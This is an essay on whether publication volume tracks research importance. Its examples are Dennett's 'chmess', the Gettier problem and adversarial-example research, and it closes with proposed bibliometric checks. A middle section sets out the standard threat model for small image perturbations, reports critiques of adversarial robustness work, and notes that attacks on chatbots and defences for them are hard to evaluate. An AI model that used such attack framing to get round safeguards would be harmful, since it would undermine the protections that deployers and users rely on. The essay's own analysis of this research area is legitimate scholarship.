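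Chmess is chess except that the king can move two squares in any direction instead of one. Dennett made the game up for the essay and doubts that it is worth playing. Even so, there is as much to prove about chmess as about chess, and the proofs are just as hard. Chess experts once accepted a "theorem" about long endgames, until a computer disproved it by finding a forced win of more than 200 moves without a capture. People who studied chmess would make similar mistakes, and others would publish corrections. Dennett imagines a published objection that Smith's criticism of Jones's proof depends on a lemma by Brown, which Garfinkle has since challenged.

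A paper on chmess could be correct, original and brilliant, but nobody plays chmess, whereas people have cared about chess for centuries. Reviewers can check whether an argument is correct and new, but neither quality shows that the question was worth asking. If journals select mainly for those qualities, a large number of accepted papers is weak evidence that a problem is important.

Dennett also explains how bright people end up working on such puzzles. A student who is unsure of their talent writes a paper on a fashionable topic and gets an A. Other students working on the topic encourage one another, and their professors have an interest in keeping it going because they are good at it. An eminent philosopher who overstates a claim also gives newcomers an easy target. A dozen of them publish corrections, cite one another and respond to the replies, and they become experts on a dispute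 about a minor mistake.

In an interview for Quartz's *One of the most famous living philosophers says much of philosophy today...*, Dennett put more of the blame on pressure to publish. He said the big questions take years to master, so young philosophers look for "toy topics" where they can quickly write a clever rebuttal.

All this is plausible, but Dennett gives no figures. His main historical example is ordinary language philosophy, and he says the work of most of J. L. Austin's promising followers was "deservedly ignored" within a few years. The revival of that approach after 2000 makes "deservedly" questionable.

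*Chmess, Abiding Significance, and Rabbit Holes* (Boghossian and Lindsay, 2017) extends the argument to projects that have some connection with reality. It argues that much academic philosophy starts from a real question but soon moves away from it. Such projects are harder to spot than pure chmess because the people working on them can always point to the real question where they began.

### How far to trust Dennett's warning signs

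Dennett suggests checking whether anybody outside academic philosophy can be made to care who is right, and teaching the topic to undergraduates who are new to it to see whether they "get it".

Gottlob Frege's logic would probably have done badly on both. In 1879 Frege published a new notation for exact reasoning, but few philosophers or mathematicians took it up. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap recalled that Frege's advanced course on it in 1913 had three students: Carnap, a friend and a retired army major. Yet Frege's work became a foundation of modern logic, which programmers now use in database languages and proof-checking software. David Chalmers, in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), includes logic among the disciplines that have split off from philosophy.

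The checks didn't fail completely, since the major was an outsider who cared. One famous success also can't show how often the checks go wrong, because hardly anyone remembers the equally obscure courses that led nowhere.

Dennett accepts that the checks are "only warning signs" and that people often ridicule the best new ideas at first. He also remarks that if a thousand flowers bloom, 995 will wilt. Suppose, taking this literally, that five projects in a thousand have lasting value, and that the checks raise a warning for 90% of the worthless projects and 40% of the valuable ones. About 103 projects then pass, three of them valuable. Passing raises a project's chance of lasting value from 0.5% to 2.9%, which helps a student choosing a topic. But a funder who rejected every project with a warning would lose two of the five valuable ones.

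Outside interest is also a kind of popularity, so it has some of the same weaknesses as a count of papers. Outsiders have the advantage that their careers don't depend on the topic, but they may not understand what an answer would explain. Philosophers do understand this, but they disagree about which work is worthless. Dennett admits that every investigation in philosophy probably seems like wasted effort to some school of thought, and that a vote wouldn't help. When Dennett later attacked analytic metaphysics, *In light of Dennett's challenge* (Leiter, 2016) reported that philosophers were responding on social media with denunciations, outrage and amusement.

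Another reply is that work on a trivial problem can produce techniques that solve an important one. A proof method invented for chmess might work for chess. Dennett does not object to abstract work as such. In *Philosophy or Auto-Anthropology?* (2019), he compares good armchair philosophy to mathematics and computer modelling, and says that it works out the assumptions and implications of "any serious body of thought". But almost any puzzle might have useful by-products, so this defence needs actual examples.

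### The Gettier problem

One of philosophy's best-known puzzles began with the idea that knowledge is justified true belief. On this definition, people know something if it is true, they believe it, and they have good reason to believe it. Edmund Gettier's three-page paper of 1963 gave two counterexamples:

- Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job for which both have applied, and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the person who will get the job has ten coins in their pocket. Smith gets the job, and happens to have ten coins too.
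- Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Smith has no idea where Brown is and picked the city at random. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown is in Barcelona.

In both cases, Smith has a justified true belief that is true only by luck, so it doesn't seem to be knowledge.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* puts the literature that followed Gettier's paper at "hundreds" of articles and sections of books. The bibliography of a 2018 volume on the problem, edited by Stephen Hetherington, runs to 17 pages. These are rough measures, but they show that a very large discussion grew out of Gettier's very short paper.

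Most of the early work tried to add a condition to the old definition. Other philosophers then looked for cases that the new definition got wrong:

| Added condition | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The belief doesn't rest on a false belief | A driver looks at the only real barn in an area full of fake ones. The driver hasn't reasoned from anything false, but many philosophers deny that the driver knows it is a barn. |
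| The fact causes the belief | The real barn causes the driver's belief, so this condition doesn't exclude the case either. |
| No further truth would undermine the justification | Some truths are misleading. Someone sees Tom steal a book, and Tom's mother lies that he has a twin who steals. The witness still seems to know, although learning what she said would undermine the evidence. |
| The person wouldn't have this reason for the belief unless it were true | Fred Dretske, who proposed this, held that people can fail to know some things that they know follow from what they know. Many philosophers find that unacceptable. |

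In *Gettier and Justified True Belief*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, Dretske explains why small repairs to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief don't work. Gettier assumed that people can be justified in believing something false, and that they are justified in believing whatever they knowingly deduce from a justified belief. If both assumptions hold, someone can deduce a truth from a justified false belief and be right by luck. Dretske concludes that at least one assumption must be rejected, and he rejects the first for the kind of justification that knowledge requires. On that view, the literature taught philosophers something substantial about evidence, even though they still disagree about the definition of knowledge.

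Many philosophers suspect that something is wrong with the whole project of solving the Gettier problem. In 2006 William Lycan called the task of saying what is wrong the "Gettier Problem problem". *What Should a Theory of Knowledge Do?* (Chudnoff 2011) explains that Lycan decided nothing was wrong, but only by rejecting some of the usual judgements about cases. For example, Lycan thinks the driver in the fake-barn case does know that the building is a barn.

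Timothy Williamson made a more fundamental criticism in 2000, arguing that the state of knowing isn't composed of more basic states. If he is right, knowledge can't be analyzed as belief plus some further ingredient, as philosophers have tried to do. Lycan replies that an analysis of knowledge doesn't have to divide it into components. Williamson still thinks highly of Gettier's paper, which he has called "a turning-point in epistemology", even though his argument implies that much of the later work was misguided.

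Chudnoff gives a different reason for thinking it misguided. Seeing a red light normally justifies someone in believing there is a red light ahead, but not if they know they have taken a pill that makes green things look red. A complete set of conditions would have to rule out such pills, odd lighting, hallucinations, invisible filters and so on. Such a set could be correct but would not explain why anyone knows anything. This is close to Dennett's charge, because papers that extended the list would contain truths but add little understanding.

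There is also a good case for the literature. Chalmers gives the claim that knowledge is not justified true belief as a rare example of philosophers largely converging. A few still dissent, such as Biro (2017), who doubts in *Non-Pickwickian Belief and 'the Gettier Problem'* that a rational person would form the beliefs that Gettier's examples require. But the consensus is about what knowledge isn't, and it comes more from the original cases than from the hundreds of attempts to repair the definition.

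The search also led to other questions. In *Post-Gettier Epistemology*, Greco (2015) describes how philosophers came to judge theories of knowledge partly by what they imply about the value of knowledge, its social side and its connection with action. These questions are easier to explain to outsiders. But in Greco's account they became important when philosophers abandoned the older method as inadequate, so they only partly vindicate the papers that used it.

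The history of the problem suggests that its method had a large effect on its popularity. In *Justified True Belief*, Verhaegh (2025) examined nine English-language textbooks on the theory of knowledge from 1899 to 1959 and found that they rarely tried to define knowledge. Many philosophers thought it couldn't be defined, and Bertrand Russell called it "a term incapable of precision". Defining knowledge became a common topic only in the late 1940s.

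By the time Gettier wrote, philosophers shared a method for analysing everyday notions such as "belief". They looked for conditions that were individually necessary and jointly sufficient, and tested them against judgements about imaginary cases. The nature of knowledge was presumably about as deep a question in 1925 as in 1965, but in 1965 philosophers had an accepted way to write a short paper about it.

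Dennett's checks give different results for different parts of the literature. Undergraduates can usually understand Gettier's cases within minutes and often find them surprising. A reply to an objection to a repair is much harder to explain to them. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Knowledge and the Gettier Problem* describes a parallel line of research on what makes a belief vulnerable to Gettier cases. The total number of papers is a poor guide to the importance of the original question because most of them are about later stages of the debate.

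### Small changes to images

Machine learning has a much larger literature with a similar pattern. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny changes to an image, often invisible to people, could make a neural network misclassify it. Many later papers studied this under nearly the same rules:

1. The researcher takes an image x with a known correct label y.
2. An imagined attacker adds a change δ, whose size ‖δ‖ must not exceed a limit ε. A typical limit is 8 steps for each pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.
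3. The attacker looks for the change that makes the model's error, L(x + δ, y), as large as possible.
4. The researcher reports the share of test images that the model then gets wrong.

The security researcher Nicholas Carlini kept a list of papers on adversarial examples of every kind. In November 2019, Carlini's reading guide (2018) described it as an unfiltered list of more than 1,000 papers. It had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. The university's continuation of the list had added 2,806 more by 1 September 2026, for a total of about 16,500.

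The continuation of the list also includes attacks on chatbots, poisoned training data and malware detection, so the number of papers on small changes to images must be much lower than the total. A statistical classifier accepts any paper that scores at least 40%, so some entries probably don't belong. Even so, the list has grown more than tenfold in under seven years.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that the field's standard rules, which require an attacker's changes to be undetectable, had little to do with security. They found well over fifty recent papers on defences that used these rules, but not one convincing real case in which an attacker would need to follow them. A common example was an altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car. Someone who wanted to cause a crash could instead cover the sign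 or knock it over, and the car's designers have to plan for missing signs anyway.

The limit on changes is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a whole image sideways by one pixel is barely visible but counts as a large change under the usual rules. The best defence for a standard set of handwritten digits failed every time Gilmer and colleagues tested it against obvious background changes that left each digit readable.

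Many of the defences also made models less accurate on ordinary images, so an attacker who submitted unaltered images and waited for a mistake would succeed more often against a defended model. Judging by its accuracy figures, one defence was worth using only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

Practitioners weren't convinced of the danger either. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations had heard of adversarial examples but regarded the threat as "futuristic" and had no tools for dealing with it. By Dennett's check of outside interest, this was a warning sign. It would have been a bad reason to abandon the whole field, however, because companies now have to protect chatbots from people who deliberately try to misuse them. (Among the nine AI safety topics compared earlier, experts rated adversarial robustness the least important.)

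The main defence is that this research always had purposes besides security. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2018 paper, added in a footnote that studying small changes can be useful basic research into how neural networks work. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that small changes can reduce a model with superhuman accuracy to random guessing, which suggests that people and machines make decisions in fundamentally different ways. Resistance to such changes therefore measures progress that ordinary accuracy doesn't.

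Goodfellow and two colleagues had proposed the small-change problem as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would work elsewhere. By 2018 that hadn't happened. The best defences trained directly on the standard measure, and their benefits didn't seem to carry over to other kinds of attack.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that the toy problem is still largely unsolved, but they defend clear problems of this kind. With language models, researchers have no formal definition of a "harmful" answer and no natural limit on what an attacker can write, and they often rely on another model to judge the results. This makes it hard to tell whether a new defence is better than an old one. Rando and colleagues recommend well-defined problems for scientific understanding and messier ones for demonstrating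 real dangers, and want each paper to state which purpose it serves. They argue that there is little hope of solving the broader problem if researchers can't solve a carefully limited one.

Any model that can resist every attack must also resist attacks limited to small changes, so solving that problem is a necessary step towards complete robustness. This is a good reason to keep some people working on it, but it may not be the most urgent step for a company whose attackers can make larger changes.

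Some lessons from work on altered images have carried over to language models, mostly lessons about what fails. Researchers once tried to detect altered images from patterns inside the model, but newer attacks defeated these detectors. Rando and colleagues point to similar weaknesses in methods that look for signs of bad behaviour inside language models. The earlier failures give researchers a reason to test the new methods harder.

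The 2018 criticism therefore applies more strongly to papers that claim to make real systems secure than to papers that study why networks fail. Carlini's list includes both kinds, and both may use the same images and limits, so its length doesn't show how much of the work has a convincing purpose.

### What makes a problem easy to publish on

The two literatures have little subject matter in common, but both offer authors the same advantages:

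| | Gettier problem | Small changes to images |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | A definition must fit every imaginary case | A change must stay within a fixed limit |
| A publishable contribution | A new case or an extra condition | A new attack or defence |
| Cost of a basic check | A few minutes' thought | An automatic test on standard images |
| Reason for the next paper | Someone finds a case that the definition gets wrong | Someone finds an attack that the defence can't stop |

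Gilmer and colleagues took the number of papers using the small-change measure as evidence that "quantifiable 'rules of the game' facilitate follow-up research". A newcomer doesn't have to justify the question, because earlier papers already have. Reviewers know what counts as a result, and the author can often get one without collecting new data. Studies of how AI affects people's skills over several years have none of these advantages.

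The effect of replies on the total can be very large. Suppose that each paper leads, on average, to r further papers that nobody would otherwise have written. If r is less than 1, a single original paper eventually produces a literature of

1/(1 − r)

papers, including itself. With r = 0.5, the total is 2. With r = 0.9 it is 10, and with r = 0.98 it is 50. A small increase in the ease of writing a reply can therefore make a literature five times as large. A more important problem may also attract more replies, so a high total doesn't prove that the problem is trivial. But two equally important problems can differ greatly in volume because one is easier to answer in a short paper.

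Extra work on a problem can produce many papers and little progress, so ease of publication doesn't show that a problem is tractable. Philosophers have published hundreds of works on Gettier cases without agreeing on a definition of knowledge, and thousands of papers on adversarial examples haven't produced a reliable defence against small changes. A problem that people solve quickly may lead to fewer papers than one on which every proposed solution fails. According to Gilmer and colleagues, three papers showed that a combined 18 defences were weaker than first reported. All 21 papers add to the publication count, although much of what they established is that the defences didn't work as claimed.

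*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) gives some evidence of how ease affects whether researchers studying a security problem work on attacks or defences. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions. Reviewers expect a defence to work on many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the models slower or less useful. Attacks also often require fewer resources, since a university laboratory can demonstrate a weakness in hardware that only the manufacturer can redesign.

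If these differences affect what people publish, there should be more papers on attacks than on defences. Zhang collected the works cited in 16 reviews of research on AI security and privacy, and found 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to one. With duplicates included, the counts are 787 and 563, or 1.40 to one. The difference is modest and depends heavily on which reviews are included. Leaving out a single review of attacks on models whose workings are hidden reduces the ratio to 1.10, while leaving out one on mathematically guaranteed defences instead raises it to 1.92.

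The differences between conferences are more informative:

| Conference | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | 3.00 |
| NDSS (security) | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS (security) | 1.95 |
| ICLR (machine learning) | 0.95 |
| ICML (machine learning) | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS (machine learning) | 0.82 |

All four security conferences have more attack papers than defence papers, while the three machine-learning conferences have slightly more defence papers. Defences are equally needed wherever researchers publish, so their importance can't explain this difference. The machine-learning figures also suggest that attacks aren't easier to publish everywhere. A new defence may be easy to publish at those conferences because researchers can report a better score on a standard test.

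Factors other than incentives could reasonably explain the imbalance between attack and defence papers. Researchers have to understand how systems fail before they can protect them, so a new field may need more attack papers at first. Zhang doubts that this explains the whole imbalance, because the gap widened as the field grew. Companies may also keep their defences private, which would make defence work look scarcer than it is. Authors may also prefer to send attacks to security conferences and defences to machine-learning ones. Zhang counted papers that reviews had cited, not submissions, so the figures can't separate authors' preferences from reviewers' standards.

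## Bibliometric checks that would test the link

Most of the evidence on paper counts comes from data collected for other purposes, and the comparison of counts with expert ratings covered only nine topics. Five further checks would test the link between publication volume and importance more directly. Each could show either that counts follow importance or that extrinsic factors explain them better.

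### Fixing the rules before counting

Anyone who counts papers has to choose a topic classification, a set of venues and a period. Suppose a researcher tries three classifications on four sets of venues and calculates 12 correlations between paper counts and importance. If counts and importance were unrelated and the 12 results were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one looked statistically significant at the 5% level. In practice the results would not be fully independent, which lowers the risk, but a researcher who picked out the strongest correlation could still easily report a link that doesn't exist.

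Researchers can guard against this by preregistering a study, which means publishing the plan before they see the results. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes a preregistered study that is a good model of procedure, although its subject is different. It asks how often alignment papers follow certain research practices, such as citing an independent check of their central claim. The plan specifies:

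- a random sample of at least 30 papers, spread across four areas of alignment research
- five yes-or-no questions about each paper
- a rule about which evidence can justify a "yes"
- two people who answer the questions separately, and a report of how well they agree
- a 95% confidence interval for every percentage

Navaie has so far reported only a pilot of ten papers, which Navaie coded alone. None of the ten cited an independent check, but with so few papers, the confidence interval for the share that do runs from 0% to 28%. If none of 30 papers cited one, the upper bound would still be 11%. Navaie also intends to include the pilot papers in the full sample. A stricter plan would leave them out, since the coder already knows their results.

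A plan for testing paper counts should also state which results would be evidence against each explanation. Silva did this for AI safety, pairing each expectation with a finding that would contradict it. In *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)*, Ng, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a 28-item checklist for reporting the finished study. They started with 32 candidate items, mostly from earlier publications, and kept those that at least 80% of the voting experts supported. A checklist helps readers see how a team counted papers, but a team can follow it and still use a poor classification.

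### Recounting under different rules

The first check would use the titles and abstracts of papers from several kinds of venue, such as machine-learning conferences, preprint archives and research forums. A team would sort the papers by topic in three ways, using narrow definitions, broad definitions and keyword lists. It would then calculate the rank correlation between paper counts and importance ratings for each combination of sorting method and venue.

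If highly rated topics had more papers in nearly every combination of venue and definition, that would support importance as the explanation, because different venues put different pressures on authors. A conference may favour work with an automatic test, whereas anyone can post an argument on a forum. If the correlation appeared only at conferences, extrinsic factors would be a better explanation. If it depended on the definition, the counts would support neither explanation.

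The conference tracker's and Silva's classifications might agree because they make the same mistakes. In Silva's study, one author labeled the papers on which two models disagreed and sided with the study's labels in 96 of 131 cases. This can't reveal papers that both models mislabeled in the same way. Human readers should therefore check a random sample from each topic, as well as some papers that the classifier rejected.

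### Relating counts to earlier ratings

The second check uses importance ratings from before the papers appeared, yearly paper counts and records of funding for each topic. A regression estimates how the count varies with one factor when the others stay the same. For topic i in year t, let Y be the number of papers and μ the number the model expects:

Yᵢₜ ~ negative binomial, with mean μᵢₜ and variance μᵢₜ + α·μᵢₜ²

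log μᵢₜ = γₜ + β₁Rᵢ + β₂Fᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + β₃Tᵢ + β₄Aᵢₜ + β₅ log(1 + Yᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

The terms are:

- R, the topic's importance rating
- F, its funding in the previous year, on a logarithmic scale
- T, its tractability rating
- A, its age in years
- Yᵢ,ₜ₋₁, its paper count in the previous year
- γ, a separate constant for each year, which allows for growth in the venues as a whole

The key number is β₁. If it is 0.2, each extra point of importance goes with about 22% more papers, since e^0.2 ≈ 1.22.

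The simpler Poisson model assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean. The tracker's totals for 17 topics have a mean of 137 and a variance of about 35,600. Funding and the other factors would explain some of that spread, but almost certainly not all, and α allows for the rest. *Causal Impact of Web Browsing and Other Factors on Research Publications* (2020) reports that a negative binomial model also fitted Indian scientists' paper counts better than a Poisson model. That study used 2016 data to explain papers in 2017, which supports a causal link but doesn't establish one, despite the title.

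A clearly positive β₁ would favour importance as the explanation. A β₁ close to zero with a narrow confidence interval, combined with a large effect of funding, would favour extrinsic factors. A wide interval around zero would favour neither. The model could also include a measure of how easy a topic is to work on. Stoeger and colleagues mention the availability of reagents and junior researchers' career prospects among the possible reasons promising genes go unstudied. In AI safety, the nearest equivalent of a reagent may be a public dataset or a standard test.

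The controls can hide part of the effect of importance. A topic may have had many papers last year because it was important then too. Suppose β₁ is 0.1 and β₅ is 0.8. One extra point of importance raises the count by 11% in the first year, and each year's increase raises the next year's count, so the long-run effect approaches 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, or about 65% more papers. Controlling for funding causes a similar problem if funders give more to important topics. The team should therefore report the model with and without these controls.

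Funding also changes slowly, which makes its effect hard to isolate. According to *Research Portfolio Analysis and Topic Prominence* (2017), a topic's funding in 2008–2010 explained 70% of the variation in funding between topics in 2011–2013, partly because many grants covered both periods.

### Why fixed effects would hide importance

Researchers often add a separate constant for each topic, called a fixed effect. This removes the influence of everything about the topic that stays the same over time, such as how easy it is to publish on. But if a topic's importance doesn't change, the fixed effect removes the influence of importance too.

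With a constant aᵢ for each topic (a fixed effect), the model contains aᵢ + β₁Rᵢ, where Rᵢ is the topic's importance rating. Both terms are the same every year, so raising β₁ by 1 and lowering each aᵢ by Rᵢ leaves every prediction unchanged, and the data can't determine which values are right. If a topic rated 5 has 100 papers every year and a topic rated 2 has ten, the tenfold gap doesn't help estimate β₁, because fixed effects compare each topic only with itself in other years.

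Fixed effects are useful for studying funding, which changes over time. To study lasting importance, the team has to compare topics with one another, and extra years of data help less than they seem to. The tracker's 17 topics over eight years provide 136 yearly counts, but a single survey would give at most 17 importance ratings to match with them.

### How many topics and raters are enough

The power of a study is its chance of detecting a relationship that really exists. To calculate it, statisticians use Fisher's z transformation, which *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* sets out. It converts a correlation r into

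z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

With n topics, the variance of z is about 1/(n − 3). The number of topics needed for 80% power at the two-sided 5% level is therefore

n = 3 + [(1.96 + 0.84)/z]²

Detecting a correlation of 0.3 (z of about 0.31) with 80% power would require about 85 topics. With nine topics, a test would detect a correlation of that size only about 12% of the time. Even with the tracker's 17 topics, the test would reach 80% power only if the correlation were about 0.63 or stronger.

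These figures assume perfect measurements. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that comes from real differences and not from error. Errors weaken a correlation as follows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of counts)

If the reliabilities are 0.5 for ratings and 0.8 for counts, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.5 × √0.4, or about 0.32, and detecting it would take about 77 topics instead of 30. A true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.19, and detecting it would take about 216 topics.

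A reliability of 0.5 is realistic for existing ratings. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, the mean importance scores of 76 areas have a variance of about 0.44. The variance among individual raters, published for 15 of those areas, ranges from 0.29 to 2.95. If 1.2 is typical, the small number of raters per area would produce a variance of about 0.22, half of the variance in the mean scores.

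At that level of agreement, a reliability of 0.8 would take about 23 raters per topic, or nearly 2,000 ratings for 85 topics. O'Brien and colleagues collected 546 assessments. Choosing raters more carefully may not reduce the number needed by much. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies and found an average agreement of only 0.34 between journal reviewers, where 1 is perfect. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) looked for causes of disagreement in 134,991 reviews of grant applications. Most of the factors it examined, which included reviewers' experience and expertise, had small effects or none.

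AI safety researchers could run a first version of this check now. Someone would have to sort papers written after the survey closed in March 2025 into O'Brien and colleagues' 76 areas, because the tracker's 17 topics are too broad. With the reliabilities above, 76 areas would give about 80% power to detect a true correlation of 0.5, though the real power would be somewhat lower because the same people rated several related areas.

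### Testing which came first

Ratings and counts could rise together because researchers work on what they think is important, because experts come to see popular topics as important, or because fashion drives both. In the third check, similar panels would rate the same topics every few years. One model would predict later counts from earlier ratings, controlling for earlier counts, and a second would predict later ratings from earlier counts, controlling for earlier ratings.

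If highly rated topics later gained papers but heavily published topics did not later rise in the ratings, this would suggest that importance drives publication volume. The opposite pattern would suggest that popularity influences opinion, which Teplitskiy and colleagues' experiment with citation counts makes plausible.

Unreliable ratings can produce that opposite pattern by themselves. Suppose that importance and publication volume never change, their true correlation is 0.5, and the reliabilities are again 0.5 and 0.8. A topic with an earlier count one standard deviation higher would seem to gain 0.18 standard deviations in later ratings, while a topic with an earlier rating one standard deviation higher would seem to gain only 0.07 in later papers. Papers would appear to influence ratings more than ratings influence papers, although neither affects the other. The team would need several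 raters per topic and a model that allows for measurement error.

Publishing the ratings could also change the result. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that funders support the highest-rated areas, and Gekker and colleagues also want to guide investment in AI security. If funders take the advice, high ratings will predict more papers even if the experts were wrong. Keeping some ratings secret until the later papers are published would prevent this.

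The existing surveys can't yet be used to track changes over time, because O'Brien and colleagues asked different questions about different topics than Gekker and colleagues did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updates a list from 2025, so a researcher could check whether the number of papers on newly added topics rose before or after they were added. But the lists have no ratings, and they draw on existing reports, so some topics may have been added because they were already popular.

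### Following topics through a grant programme

The fourth check compares yearly paper counts for a topic with a grant programme and similar topics without one, over several years before and after the programme opens or closes. Suppose the funded topic goes from 20 papers a year to 60 while a comparison topic goes from 30 to 60. The comparison topic doubled, so the funded one would probably have reached about 40 without the programme. The other 20 papers a year are an estimate of the programme's effect.

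If publications on a topic rose when the money arrived and fell when it stopped, that would favour an extrinsic explanation. Myers found that the effects of targeted grants faded within four to five years. Importance would gain some support if the topic grew no faster than its comparison during the programme and publication held steady afterwards. If the programme caused the original growth, continued publication after it closes is weaker evidence, because researchers may still be using the skills and equipment it paid for.

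Funding programmes often open at the same time as other changes. *The Memory of Science* (2016) attributes one field's burst of growth in the late 1980s to both discoveries and directed funding. Comparing the years before and after would attribute all of that growth to the funding. Researchers may also add a programme's vocabulary to work they would have done anyway, so the team should check what they published before the programme opened.

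The best test cases are funding programmes that close for reasons unrelated to their subject. The FTX Future Fund, which had made grants for AI safety, collapsed in November 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. ChatGPT came out the same month, so the effect of the lost funding can't be measured from the total number of safety papers. Comparing safety topics that relied heavily on the fund with those that didn't might still work, but only if ChatGPT affected both groups about equally.

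### Measuring what later papers add

The fifth check asks whether a growing literature produces anything besides more papers. There are at least three things to measure.

**New concepts.** *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science* (2015) counts the distinct phrases in papers' titles to measure how many concepts they cover. Larger literatures contain more phrases simply because of their size, so a fair comparison would use the same number of papers from each period. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) looks for terms whose users mostly cite one founding paper, and identifies 362,282 concepts. It leaves out terms that appear in fewer than ten papers, which would be a serious problem for a topic like AI control, which has nine papers in the tracker.

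New terms don't always express new ideas. *A review on the novelty measurements of academic papers* (2025) notes that it can be hard to tell whether a keyword names a paper's topic or its contribution. A trivial literature can also produce new terms quickly, since each variation on a puzzle may get its own name.

**Settled questions.** A panel could list a topic's open questions, and ten years later other experts could judge which ones researchers had settled. These experts shouldn't know how many papers were published on each topic. This check comes closest to measuring progress, but it takes a lot of work, and the experts may mistake agreement for a correct answer.

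The team could measure use outside the topic by counting citations from authors who don't work on it, along with mentions in government documents, news reports and patents. *Science as a Public Good* (2021) found that research from fields with more funding per paper was also used more in all three. This could mean that funders support useful fields or that well-funded fields are better at promoting their work.

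For small topics, use outside academia may be too rare to measure. *Will This Idea Spread Beyond Academia?* (2020) followed new scientific concepts and found that about 2.7% reached patents. About 11.3% of the biology and health concepts reached clinical trials. At the 2.7% rate, there is a 58% chance that none of a topic's 20 new concepts would reach a patent.

If research on highly rated topics kept settling questions and producing ideas that outsiders use, the large literatures on those topics would be better evidence of their importance. If papers multiplied while all three measures stayed flat, ease of publication or fashion would be a more likely explanation for the growth. This check would undervalue theoretical work that takes decades to find a use, as Frege's logic did.

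### What citation measures add

Citations show how often researchers use a paper, so unlike a count of papers, they can distinguish a topic with 50 ignored papers from one with 50 papers that others rely on. They can also help trace a topic that continues under another name.

*In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) compared citations with the scores that specialist panels gave 87,739 articles for originality, significance and rigour in the UK's national research assessment. More-cited articles tended to score higher in all 34 subject areas, but the correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.57 and were weakest in the arts and humanities. No number of citations guaranteed a top score. Some panels could consult citation data when assessors disagreed, so the two measures weren't fully independent. Panels can also give high scores to excellent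 work on minor problems.

Citations share one of the main biases of paper counts, because growth raises both. Suppose each paper on a topic cites 10 papers from the topic's previous year. If output is steady, the average paper receives 10 citations the next year. If output doubles every year, it receives 20, even if researchers think no more highly of the papers. *The association between topic growth and citation impact of research publications* (2021) found that, in eight disciplines, papers in fast-growing topics were substantially more likely to receive more than three citations. *The Gerontocratization of Science* (2024) reports that papers have collected more citations in their first two years as yearly output has grown.

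*The Memory of Science* corrects for this by converting citations to their value in 2010, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. Researchers also commonly divide a paper's citations by the average for its field and year. The field has to be broad here, because dividing by the topic's own average would give every topic an average of 1 and remove the differences under study, just as fixed effects do. Counting only citations from outside the topic guards better against growth, although fashion and famous authors can still attract citations from outsiders.

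### What philosophy's data can support now

Citation measures are harder to use in philosophy. *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900-2007* (2008) found that the share of uncited papers had fallen in every broad field except the humanities. *Do bibliometrics introduce gender, institutional or interdisciplinary biases into research evaluations?* (2022) concluded that citation counts are useless for measuring quality in some arts and humanities fields.

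Citations can still help to map philosophical debates. Healy (2013), in *A Co-Citation Network for Philosophy*, collected about 2,200 articles that four leading journals had published over twenty years. Healy linked two works whenever the same article cited both, which produced recognisable groups of works on subjects such as consciousness, free will and causation. The articles contained about 34,000 citations, or about 15 per article. Healy argues that because philosophers cite so little, each citation is more informative about what they are discussing. But only about 520 works had ten or more citations, so a small topic would have few such works to compare.

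The raw data also needed correcting by hand, and several philosophers helped find the errors. Twelve citations credited Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* to Christine Korsgaard, and a nonexistent work by "Anonymous" ranked 119th. Mistakes of this size matter much more when a typical work has ten citations than when it has a thousand.

| Check | Can philosophers do it now? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
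| Recounting under different rules | Yes for the counts, by comparing keyword searches, Weatherson's topic model and citation groups | These sources cover different journals and years, and there are no ratings to compare with the counts |
| Relating counts to earlier ratings | No | No survey rates the importance of philosophical problems |
| Testing which came first | No | It needs such a survey at two or more dates |
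| Following grant programmes | Only as case studies | Few records of rejected applications survive |
| Measuring what later papers add | In part, by reading papers and tracing citations | Philosophers often disagree about whether a question is settled |

A survey asking philosophers to rate the importance of problems would do the most to fill these gaps, and it needn't be very large. If philosophers agreed about as much as the AI safety experts did, 85 problems with 23 raters each would be enough to detect a true correlation of roughly 0.4 between importance and paper counts. About 100 philosophers could supply those ratings if each judged 20 problems.
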